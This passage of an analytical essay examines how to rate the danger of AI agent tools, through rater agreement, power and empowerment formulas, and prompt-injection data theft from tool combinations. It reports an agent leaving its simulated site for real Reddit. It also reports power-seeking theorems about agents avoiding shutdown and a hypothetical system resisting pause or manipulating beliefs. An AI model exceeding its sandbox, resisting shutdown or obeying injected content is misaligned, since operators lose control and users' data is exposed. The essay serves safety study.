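None of these labels measures danger. "Action", for example, covers both adding a calendar entry and wiping a disk. The payment scale comes closest, since each level gives the agent more direct control over money. Level 0 means no payment function, level 1 only shows payment information, level 2 creates a payment request or link, level 3 pays through an outside service such as Stripe, and level 4 pays directly, as from a cryptocurrency wallet. But pay_invoice would probably get a 3 however much money was in the account. Trained people reached a kappa of 0.42 on how a server handles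 payments, so without better guidance they seem unlikely to agree much more on how much harm the payments could do.

### Agreement on tool risk itself

The nearest thing to a reliability test of danger ratings comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*. They wanted software that finds tools for an agent to prefer the less risky ones, so they needed a risk level for each of 6,108 tools from two public collections. The levels describe what could happen if an agent had the tool, without regard to any particular call or setting:

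1. **Safe:** the tool only reads, with no side effects or sensitive access.
2. **Low:** it makes minor reversible changes or reads personal data that isn't sensitive.
3. **Medium:** it reads sensitive data or makes lasting changes.
4. **High:** it acts irreversibly, or touches security controls or system permissions.
5. **Critical:** it could cause large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy.

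Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) rated each tool from its name and description. If all three chose the same level, that became the label. If their ratings were one level apart, Li and colleagues used the middle rating. They reviewed wider disagreements themselves.

| | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 2,032 | 4,076 |
| All three chose the same level | 45.7% | 84.4% |
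| One level apart | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The same raters, using the same five levels, agreed far more on Seal-Tools than on UltraTool. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tool descriptions, which follow a standard format in Seal-Tools but are more varied and often more abstract in UltraTool. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how developers describe their tools rather than from the scale or the raters.

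A person with expertise in agents then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the labels. The person's ratings matched the labels for 60% of the tools and were within one level for 77%, with a weighted kappa of 0.36. The wider disagreements mostly concerned tools that gave vague access to personal, financial or health data, which the person rated as more dangerous. Raters could also disagree about the office assistant's read_calendar. It is level 2 if the entries aren't sensitive and level 3 if they are, and raters can't tell which from its description.

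The 0.36 is not directly comparable with the two alphas, because it is a different statistic on a smaller, mixed sample. It also rests on one expert's judgment, and another might have agreed with the models. Still, it is some way below what most people would want before relying on a label.

*AgentBoundary* (2026), a study of a different task, reports much higher agreement. It includes ratings of tool calls that agents had actually made, on a scale from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk). Where people labelled the same case more than once, the risk scores matched exactly 91.5% of the time. Allowing a difference of one level raised this only to 91.7%, so in nearly every disagreement the scores were at least two levels apart, with one person seeing a danger that the other didn't. This is probably because most calls were plainly harmless, which would also raise the raw agreement.

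In *AgentBoundary*, people and a model judge rated tool risk within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. That test is lenient, because two raters choosing levels at random on a four-level scale would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models choose over-privileged tools. They had two people with AI safety experience review each scenario independently, and threw out any in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. This makes sense for a test of models, since every remaining case has a clear answer. But they don't report how often the reviewers disagreed, and the cases they threw out are the ones a rating scheme would most need to handle.

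### Language models as raters

With tens of thousands of tools to label, developers will probably use models for most of the work, but different models don't reliably agree. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, three models annotated treatment recommendations using identical instructions. Every kappa between them was below 0.5, and the average was 0.118. One category had high percentage agreement, but only because almost all the cases were of the same kind. Stein also found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed less than 70% of the time when assigning tools to very specific work tasks, and he left those labels out of his main analysis. Newer models may well do better.

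High agreement between models is not entirely reassuring either, because models also agree when they make the same errors. Suppose three models rate tools as either safe or dangerous, and each is wrong about 20% of them. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong for only about 10% of tools. If they all make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, they agree perfectly and so look more reliable, but the vote is still wrong for 20%.

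The results from Li and colleagues are consistent with the models sharing some errors. The three models agreed fairly well with each other, but the human rater judged vague access to private data to be more dangerous than the final labels indicated. The human rater may instead have been overcautious. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need several human raters and some outside evidence of what the tools can reach. Until then, a second model is a poor substitute for a person for catching mistakes, although it is an inexpensive way to find tools with unclear descriptions.

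### What raises agreement, and what it can cost

One remedy is to replace a score with a short series of questions. Security researchers designed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an alternative to CVSS, to work this way. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes the version that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses. The rater answers four questions in a decision tree. One is whether attackers can automate an attack on the flaw, which the rater answers yes or no. The answers lead to one of four labels, each with a recommended response to the flaw.

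Asking fewer questions makes raters more likely to agree. If two raters answer each question alike 90% of the time, and independently, they will match on all eight questions only 43% of the time, but on all four questions 66% of the time. A tree also needs no formula, so raters can see what each answer leads to. But a tree doesn't make an unclear question clearer. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that SSVC relies on qualitative judgements, which organisations may interpret differently.

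A tree for agent tools might look like this:

1. Can the tool run arbitrary commands or control a whole computer? If so, rate it critical.
2. If not, can it send money or information to an outsider, or delete something permanently? If so, rate it high.
3. If not, can it read private data or change anything? If so, rate it medium.
4. Otherwise, rate it low.

Most raters would put run_shell at critical, send_email and pay_invoice at high, and read_calendar at medium. search_web is harder to rate because every search sends a query to an outside company. A literal-minded rater would call it high, while most people would call it low. The designer could settle this with a rule that search queries don't count as sending information. Raters would then agree, but an agent could still type a firm's secrets into the search box, and the rating would no longer reflect that risk.

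Fixed examples involve the same trade-off. They seem to help raters, but they can also teach everyone the same doubtful answer. The official CVSS documents include 29 flaws with their scores explained, and Wunder and colleagues found that raters who consulted the documents while scoring did better than those who didn't. They didn't assign anyone to use the documents, though, so more careful raters may have been more likely to look. Stein's instructions to the model include an example server with almost no documentation, which is rated payment level 0 on the assumption that it isn't for payments. Raters who follow this example will agree about every such server, whether or not it can move money. That may be good enough for counting tools, but a danger rating should treat missing information as a reason for caution.

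Merging levels is not a fully dependable way to reduce disagreement. It removes disagreements between neighbouring levels, and in Li and colleagues' sample the human rater differed from 17% of the labels by one level. But agreement on the CVSS scope question was among the worst in the study, even though the question has only two possible answers. Stein's raters agreed more when choosing among three kinds of direct impact than between two kinds of generality. The clarity of the question seems to matter more than the number of answers. Merging also removes distinctions that a buyer may need.

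Better descriptions look more promising, because they raise agreement without making the scale cruder. Raters can't agree about data that a developer hasn't mentioned, and averaging their ratings hides the omission. If independent ratings differ by two or more levels, whoever runs the scheme could ask the developer exactly which records the tool can read and whom it can contact. The raters would then be working from the same facts, and any remaining disagreement would be about how bad the harm is.

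## Can the power a tool gives be calculated?

Raters who have the same facts can still disagree about how much a tool lets an agent do. A formula might settle that disagreement, since everyone who enters the same facts gets the same number. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such formulas, and three could plausibly apply to tools: a count of the agent's options, a measure in bits called *empowerment*, and an average over many possible goals called POWER.

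All three need a model of the agent's surroundings. The model lists the *states* the world can be in, such as "invoice 12 is settled", and the actions that lead from one state to another. A person could write such a model by hand for a tool with a few fixed functions, but not for run_shell.

### Counting options

Economists have long asked when one set of options gives a person more freedom of choice than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms that look hard to reject, and proved that anyone who accepts them all must rank sets simply by counting the options. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, give the axioms these names:

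- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** every set with a single option gives the same amount of freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity:** two options give more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

A small example shows how the axioms lead to counting. Suppose one assistant can book a room or order lunch, and another can print a page or send a reminder. By indifference, an assistant that can only book a room has as much freedom as one that can only print a page. Independence keeps them equal when both can also order lunch, so {book, lunch} equals {print, lunch}. The same reasoning makes {print, lunch} equal to {print, reminder}, so the two original assistants have equal freedom. Similar steps work for larger sets, and monotonicity puts any set of three above any set of two.

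Every step of the argument still holds if we replace "print a page" with "empty the firm's bank account", and the two assistants still come out equal.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule "naive" and gave an example of its weakness. A red car seems to add more freedom for someone who can already take the train than for someone who already has a blue car, but independence rules out any difference. Basteck and Lojkine partly repair this by counting two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. Two payments that differ only in their reference number would then count as one, but emptying the account would still count for no more than ordering lunch.

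Counting outcomes does have some justification, though. If an agent's preferences are completely random and it can bring about 20 of 100 possible outcomes, there is a 20% chance that its favourite is among them. Basteck and Lojkine prove a more general version of this, in which other people's choices also affect what the agent can get.

### Empowerment

A tool can have many possible outcomes without giving the agent control over any of them. A function that applies a random discount from a list of 1,000 has 1,000 possible outcomes, but the agent can't choose which one it gets. Empowerment measures only the differences the agent's actions make.

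The idea comes from communication engineering. Treat the agent's action as a message sent down a wire, and the later state of the world as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the *channel capacity* of this wire, the most information it can carry. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present state, A the action and S′ the next state. The quantity I is the *mutual information* between the action and what follows:

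I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H stands for entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. H(S′ | s) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which action the agent took, and H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the action. The "max" means we use the mix of actions that makes the difference largest.

In one of Belikov's examples, an agent in the middle of a small grid can move up, down, left or right. If it picks each direction a quarter of the time, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about its next position and none after learning the move, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. Ten equally likely outcomes would give about 3.32 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

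Unreliable tools score lower. The random discount scores 0 bits, because knowing that the agent asked for a discount doesn't help anyone predict its size. A perfect on-off switch scores 1 bit, but a switch that does the opposite of what the agent asked 11% of the time scores about half a bit.

Belikov stresses that empowerment depends on the state, the available actions and how the world responds, not on how the agent behaves. It therefore measures what an agent can do, as a danger rating should.

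The rater has to decide how far ahead to look. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where the answer keeps changing as the number of steps alternates between odd and even. The paper also shows that empowerment can miss a difference between two sequences of choices. Suppose one travel tool lets an agent choose a flight and then a hotel, while in another the choice of flight determines the hotel. A measure based only on where the agent could be after one step, or after two, can give both tools the same score.

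### POWER

Turner and colleagues preferred to define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one number for each state of the world. To calculate an agent's POWER in a given state:

1. Draw a goal at random from some collection of goals.
2. Find the highest total reward that a perfect decision-maker could get for that goal, starting from this state. Rewards count for less the later they come, shrinking by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, at each step.
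3. Subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent didn't choose.
4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns the total into a kind of average per step. Otherwise it would grow without limit as γ approached 1.
5. Average the result over all the goals.

In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the best achievable total, R(s) is the reward for the starting state, and E means the average over goals.

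In their main example, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A permanently shut-down agent can only stay in that state, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there gets the higher of two random numbers, so its POWER is 2/3 on average. If it can visit the other state but must come straight back each time, its POWER falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

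The pattern extends to any number of states. If an agent can reach n end states in one step and stay in any of them, it gets the highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages n/(n + 1). The chance that at least one of the numbers exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ, and averaging this over x from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/(n + 1).

The answer depends heavily on the collection of goals in step 1. If every goal in the collection rewards only being shut down, the shut-down state has the highest POWER. To deal with this, Turner and colleagues take any collection of goals and rearrange which states get which rewards in every possible way. They then compare two states by counting the versions in which each has more POWER. If one state offers a copy of everything the other does, and more, it wins or ties the count. But this gives an order rather than a number, and many pairs of states don't match up neatly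 enough to compare.

### What one tool adds

On any of these measures, a tool's rating is the agent's score with the tool minus its score without it. The rating depends on what else the agent has, and some tools add more together than they do separately.

Suppose an agent can reach 9 end states, and a new tool lets it reach 99. As before, the result of each action is certain, the agent can stay in any end state, and rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The tool raises POWER from 0.90 to 0.99 and empowerment from 3.2 to 6.6 bits. The table compares this tool with two others.

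| End states, without and with the tool | Options added | Empowerment added | POWER added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 1.00 bit | 0.167 |
| 9 → 99 | 90 | 3.46 bits | 0.090 |
| 99 → 999 | 900 | 3.34 bits | 0.009 |

Each measure ranks a different tool highest. The tool that adds 900 options, going from 99 to 999, ranks highest by counting. The tool that goes from 9 to 99 ranks highest by empowerment, because the increase in a logarithm depends on the ratio, and 99 is 11 times 9 while 999 is about 10 times 99. The tool that adds just one option ranks highest by POWER.

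POWER behaves this way because it measures how much better the agent could do at a typical goal. With 9 options, the agent already averages 0.90 out of a possible 1, so no tool can add more than 0.10. This makes sense for describing an agent with an ordinary goal, but it is awkward for a danger rating, because an agent with 99 harmless options would gain at most 0.01 from run_shell.

For a single agent with one fixed set of existing tools, the three measures would at least put new tools in the same order in this simple world. That order still depends on how the rater divides the world into states. Suppose pay_invoice can make one payment of up to €500 to any of 20 suppliers, or do nothing:

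| What counts as a different end state | End states | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which supplier gets money, if any | 21 | 4.4 bits | 0.955 |
| Supplier and amount in whole euros | 10,001 | 13.3 bits | 0.9999 |
| Supplier and amount in cents | 1,000,001 | 19.9 bits | 0.999999 |

The same payment tool scores more than four times as many bits when payments are counted in cents as when they are counted by supplier, so comparing payments counted in cents with emails counted by recipient would be meaningless. A standard could fix the units for payments, since money has natural ones, but it is much harder to say how many different emails an agent can send.

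The choice of goals matters just as much to POWER. Suppose an agent has 9 end states and a tool adds a tenth. If all ten rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the tool adds about 0.009. If the original nine rewards only range up to 0.1, because they concern small matters such as fonts, while the new one still ranges up to 1, the tool adds about 0.41. If no goal in the collection rewards the new state, the tool adds nothing. POWER can therefore reflect that some options matter more than others, which the other two measures ignore. But raters have to supply the values themselves, so two people who disagree about how much a payment matters will get different scores.

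None of the three measures accounts for harm to others. Each would give the same result whether the 90 new end states were 90 typefaces or 90 strangers' bank accounts. A tool that can only wipe the firm's backups adds one end state, so an agent that already has 9 gains about 0.15 bits and 0.009 of POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others.

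### The trouble with perfect agents

Channel capacity and POWER both assume that the agent makes the best possible use of its actions. This usually makes sense for rating affordances, because a rating should still hold when the firm switches to a better model. But the assumption gives odd results when success depends on information the agent doesn't have. As Turner and colleagues point out, some course of action would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

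Passwords create the same problem for agent tools. If an agent can type into a login form, then each account on the site has some string of characters that would let the agent in. A calculation that assumes perfect choices would count all those accounts as reachable and give a plain web browser an enormous score.

Turner and colleagues offer a variant of POWER that replaces the perfect decision-maker with the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding the one right action among an astronomical number. With the random rewards used above, an agent that knows nothing and acts randomly scores 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. This variant gives a more realistic answer about passwords, but its score depends on the agent's knowledge and skill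 as well as on the tool it was meant to rate.

### Estimating the empowerment of real agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures what agents do instead of modelling what a perfect agent could do. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, like ordinary empowerment, but it uses the agent's real mix of actions instead of the best possible mix.

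For each step in a transcript, the calculation compares how likely a later state was before the action with how likely it was given the action. A step scores 1 bit if clicking a link makes a page twice as likely to appear, and 0 if the click makes no difference. The estimator picks the later state at random, favouring states a few steps ahead, and averages the scores over many steps and transcripts.

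Nobody can look up these probabilities for real web pages, because almost every page contains different text. Song and colleagues therefore trained a program, EELMA, to estimate them. A small language model first converts each action and each observation into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get similar numbers. The program then learns to pick the observation that really came later from a batch drawn mostly from other transcripts. It does this once with only the present observation and once with the action as well. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action mattered. The calculation uses no goals or rewards, although the agents were doing tasks when they produced the transcripts.

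Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of two small games, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting how often each action led to each state. In one, the agent moves around a grid with boxes in it. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. With four disks and three rods, it has 81 possible arrangements. EELMA's estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order.

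They then had a language model reword the observations. Direct counting now treated each new wording as a new state, and its typical error rose to 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle. EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

The grid game also comes close to comparing an agent with and without a tool. An agent penned in by fixed boxes can only move back and forth between two squares, so its empowerment is very low. An agent that starts penned in but can push the boxes has higher empowerment than one with an open path between fixed boxes.

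But effective empowerment also changed when the available actions stayed the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the puzzle. To compare two tools this way, a rater would have to keep the model, prompt and memory fixed, and the result would apply only to that combination.

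### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment did better at the tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping site. The researchers suggest that models navigated that site easily but struggled to reason about prices.

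The correlation fell to 0.39 when all the sites were pooled. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.55 bits on the shopping site, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 bits in the shop's administration panel but did slightly better at its tasks. A bit evidently doesn't mean the same thing on different sites. This is a serious problem for rating tools, because a rating is meant to compare tools that act on different surroundings, such as an email tool and a payment tool.

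The second realistic test was τ-bench, in which agents use tools to handle customer service requests. Three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline requests, which matched the order of their performance. On retail requests the order was reversed, for reasons that had little to do with control. Song and colleagues' pooled correlation for τ-bench was 0.71, but it is based on only six combinations of model and task. The models in both tests are now well behind the best ones, so the exact scores matter less than the kinds of mistake the method made.

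### A login, and two kinds of false alarm

The most encouraging result for danger ratings comes from a version of the shop's administration panel that didn't log the agent in automatically, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, but failed all 20 attempts without that memory. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed all 182 of its attempts.

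Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative scores come from estimation error.) The difference was clear for passwords, at 0.15 against −0.11 bits. For usernames, the difference could have been due to chance, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. The lack of a clear difference for usernames makes sense, because a correct username gives no access without the right password.

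The agent got no task reward for logging in, and nobody had marked logins as important for the estimator. Current labels can easily miss this kind of danger, as they can when an agent creates a cloud account. Effective empowerment captures this danger because it measures what the agent can do afterwards. The agent also gained this access without a new tool, so a rating assigned before the session would not have changed.

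The method also gave high scores for reasons other than ability. On the simulated Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B had quite high empowerment despite doing poorly at its tasks. In about 40% of its attempts, it had left the simulation and gone to outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where empowerment fails to track ability, and for their purposes it is. For a danger rating, the high score seems appropriate, because operators should want to know when an agent leaves its test environment and reaches things they didn't mean it to reach.

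The reversed scores on retail requests are harder to defend. The models completed only 3% to 7% of these tasks. The smaller models kept inventing tool calls, and each invalid call produced a different error message. Because the message depended on the call, the estimator recorded a lot of influence, although nothing in the shop had changed. Measuring changes in the shop's database instead of the text the agent sees might fix this, but then a tool that only reads data would score zero, however private the data.

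Simpler measures did worse. Song and colleagues also scored agents by how varied their visited states were, and in τ-bench that score had a correlation of −0.71 with performance. Confused agents also visit varied states. Empowerment at least measures whether the action changed what happened, though not whether the change matters.

To rate pay_invoice this way, a firm could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the tool and take the difference between the two estimates. Song and colleagues didn't try this with real tools. It should be affordable, since they put the extra computing at about 5% of the cost of collecting the transcripts. The larger problem is that pay_invoice would get a low score if the agent never made an unrequested payment. The score would then depend on the model's good behaviour, which a hidden instruction or a new version of the model could undo.

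Perfect-agent measures have the opposite fault, because they count what an agent could do if it guessed every password. A sensible compromise would be to test several capable models, each trying to use the tool in as many ways as it can, and take the highest score. Even this would underrate send_email. People usually send an email to change what somebody believes or does, and Song and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture that kind of influence.

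### Thorstad's objections to POWER

Turner and colleagues devised POWER to support a prediction about how agents behave, not to rate tools. They proved that in many environments, an agent does best under most goals by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. They conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems don't show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. One objection is that the proofs concern only shutdown and options, and resisting shutdown is not the same as seeking control over people. He also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people,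 fairness and the law.

He seems right about that gap, but a danger rating doesn't have to bridge it, because the rating doesn't include intent. Two of his other arguments do raise problems for ratings.

The first concerns what he calls Dreamland, which replaces an agent's single shut-down state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then the danger would have an easy fix. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the states are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it undermines the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, which also relied on counting states.

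Under the earlier formula, a tool that offered 99 ways to count sheep would give an agent a POWER of 0.99. As with the red and blue cars, the formula can't determine which states differ in ways that matter, so somebody has to decide.

Thorstad also objects to the use of reshuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one that he could easily have ended up with. He argues that we likewise can't infer much about an agent trained with some care from the fact that most reshuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown. For the same reason, completely random goals are a poor guide to how anybody will use pay_invoice. A rater could instead draw goals from real customers' requests and known attacks, but would then have to decide how much weight to give the attacks.

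Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They note that some reshuffled goals may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, though they think goals without bad incentives may be hard to find. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extended the theorems from perfect decision-makers to a wide range of other ways of making decisions. This helps answer the objection that real agents are never perfect, but it doesn't establish which goals training is likely to produce.

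### Measuring what people lose

Thorstad also observes that POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and that an agent might use it to save the whales. A danger rating should depend more on what other people could lose than on what the agent gains.

Turner's dissertation includes an indirect way to measure such losses, called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent is rewarded for its task but penalized for changing its own ability to do a range of other tasks, which the designers can choose at random. Spilling paint in a factory would interfere with every task that needs a clean floor, so the agent has a reason to be careful. The method worked in simple simulated worlds, but it uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for everybody else's. When the gym assistant took another customer off a waiting list, the customer lost a chance at the class, but the assistant probably lost no abilities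 of its own.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures the bystander's empowerment directly and explains why checking which states remain reachable isn't enough. Suppose an assistant takes over a firm's meeting-room bookings. Every room might still be available at every hour, but if a colleague's requests no longer affect who gets which room, she has lost control. If instead her choice has narrowed from eight slots to two, her empowerment has fallen from 3 bits to 1.

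Basteck and Lojkine also distinguish a person's freedom, the range of outcomes they can choose for themselves, from their power over others. In one example, three people take turns choosing from objects a, b and c, and the second and third both like a best and c least. The first person can take any of the three, so their freedom is 3. The second person gets b if the first takes a, and gets a otherwise, so the first person's power over the second is 2. A rater could similarly count how many different outcomes a tool lets an agent cause for people outside the firm, but giving a stranger €5 would count the same as taking €5 from them.

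*Disempowerment* measures try to capture the direction of the change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for a person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = (value the person could attain alone) − (average value the person attains with the AI)

Both values use the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached 0.7 alone but reaches 0.5 after months of relying on the system, the index is 0.2. A negative index means the system helped. The analysis leaves out cases where the advice changes the person's goals, which may be how some of the most worrying systems would work.

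Other researchers want AI systems to aim to increase human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of how well people can attain a wide range of goals, given what they know about the AI's actions and what they expect from each other. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) examines how a system might behave if it tried to raise such a measure across a population. Many of the system's incentives look good, but it might manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it. These problems arise from making the measure an agent's goal, so a rater who only wants to score a tool can avoid them.

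For that purpose, the useful figure would be the largest loss of human power that an agent could cause with the tool. Suppose the office manager's firm can afford any one of nine plans, which gives it a POWER of 0.90 on the earlier assumptions. If the assistant used pay_invoice to empty the account and left only one plan open, the firm's POWER would drop to 0.50, so the tool would score 0.40. A tool that offered 90 typefaces would score 0, although it would give the assistant far more options than pay_invoice.

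This is closer to what a danger rating should measure, but the rater still has to choose the states, the goals and whose losses to count. It also misses harms that don't reduce anyone's options. If send_email exposes a customer's medical records, the customer may still be able to do almost everything they could before, so the score would hardly change.

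## Can a tool be rated apart from the other tools beside it?

A tool's POWER or empowerment score depends on what the agent could already do without it. A danger rating can also depend on the agent's other tools. Anyone can see from pay_invoice alone that it moves money, but some harms need two or three tools, none of which looks especially dangerous by itself. The clearest example is the theft of private data.

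### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an agent. (Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".) The agent must have:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an outsider could control
- a way to send data out

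The combination is dangerous because language models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. This kind of theft fails if any one condition is missing, because then there is nothing to steal, the outsider can't influence the model, or the data can't be sent out.

The table shows which conditions each of the office assistant's tools meets, assuming that pay_invoice returns only a confirmation and that run_shell can access the manager's files and the internet.

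| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_calendar | Yes | Yes, in invitations | No |
| search_web | No | Yes | Only in search queries |
| send_email | No | No | Yes |
| pay_invoice | No | Arguable, since outsiders write the invoices | Only in the payment reference |
| run_shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five tools make ten pairs. Four of these include run_shell, which meets all three conditions alone. Of the other six, the pair of read_calendar and send_email clearly meets all three, although neither tool does alone. Pairing read_calendar with search_web or pay_invoice also meets them if the rater counts a search query or a payment reference as a way to send data out. The remaining three pairs give no access to private data.

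Iyer and Babu's tiers would put both read_calendar and search_web at "low", so two low-rated tools can arguably meet all the conditions for data theft together.

Checking every pair isn't enough either. Suppose the firm blocks invitations from outside, so only staff can write to the calendar, and the rater doesn't count search queries as a way to send data out. Then no two of read_calendar, search_web and send_email complete the set, but all three do.

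Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An assistant with search_web and pay_invoice has no private data to leak, but untrusted content could still influence whom it pays. A full rating would need a similar short list of conditions for each kind of harm.

### How often harmless parts combine

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for much the same three properties in 12,230 MCP tools from 1,360 servers. A language model flagged 5,666 of the tools based on their descriptions, with people checking its answers. The researchers then ran the flagged tools in a real application and found that only 1,062 had at least one of the properties in practice.

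| Properties found in practice | Tools |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content only | 472 |
| Private data only | 391 |
| Way to send data out only | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

A rater who flagged only the tools that meet all three conditions by themselves would flag two out of 12,230. But choosing one tool from each of the top three rows gives 472 × 391 × 180, or about 33 million, combinations that meet all three. Nobody will ever install most of these combinations. Still, as Willison points out, MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and the company behind each tool can't control what a user installs alongside it.

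People also seem able to agree on these properties. Zhao and colleagues' three reviewers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.3 for Stein's raters when they judged whether a server was general-purpose. The comparison is a little unfair to Stein, because only Zhao's reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before they decided.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested what agents do with such combinations. They used *skills*, packaged procedures that an agent can call much as it calls a tool. One group of tests paired a read-only skill that finds things with another skill that acts on them. The researchers counted a run as harmful only if something in the simulated environment changed, not if the agent only described a harmful step. The share of harmful runs was close to zero when agents had one skill at a time and reached 33.6%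 when they had both.

Xie and colleagues calculate the risk of a sequence of skills by multiplying two probabilities:

risk = (chance that the agent follows the sequence) × (chance that the sequence then ends in harm)

If an agent follows a sequence 40% of the time and half of those runs end in harm, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. How often an agent follows the sequence depends heavily on the model, so the 33.6% might be quite different for another agent. A danger rating can only record that the harmful sequence is possible.

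Another group of tests showed a danger that Willison's conditions don't cover. Agents decided whether to approve requests, sometimes after reading advice or findings from another skill. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0% when agents had this extra context. A remark such as "this request appears documented" is only advice, but an agent may treat it as permission. If the office assistant gained a tool that checks whether invoices are complete, a favourable report might make it more likely to pay, and labels about private data or outside communication would not alert the firm to that risk.

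In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) uses three items to prove that two safe systems can be unsafe when combined. Suppose *u* and *v* together make a forbidden outcome *f* possible, and nothing else does. A system with only *u* is safe, and so is a system with only *v*, but a system with both is not. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades and doesn't claim that the mathematics is new. The paper's contribution is to apply it to agents, where developers often approve each component separately.

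Operators of computer networks had the same difficulty well before language models. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) concerns networks of computers that officials have approved one by one. For example, one computer might be secure enough to keep top-secret files apart from secret ones, and another to keep secret files apart from public ones, but neither is secure enough to keep top-secret files apart from public ones. Once somebody links the two, an attacker could move top-secret data to the secret level on the first machine, then to the public level on the second. The paper gives a fast method for finding such routes.

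### What no algorithm can decide

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) contains a result that seems at first to rule out any general check on combinations of tools. The paper represents a computer's access rights as a table. Each row is a *subject*, such as a running program, and each column is an *object*, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read it.

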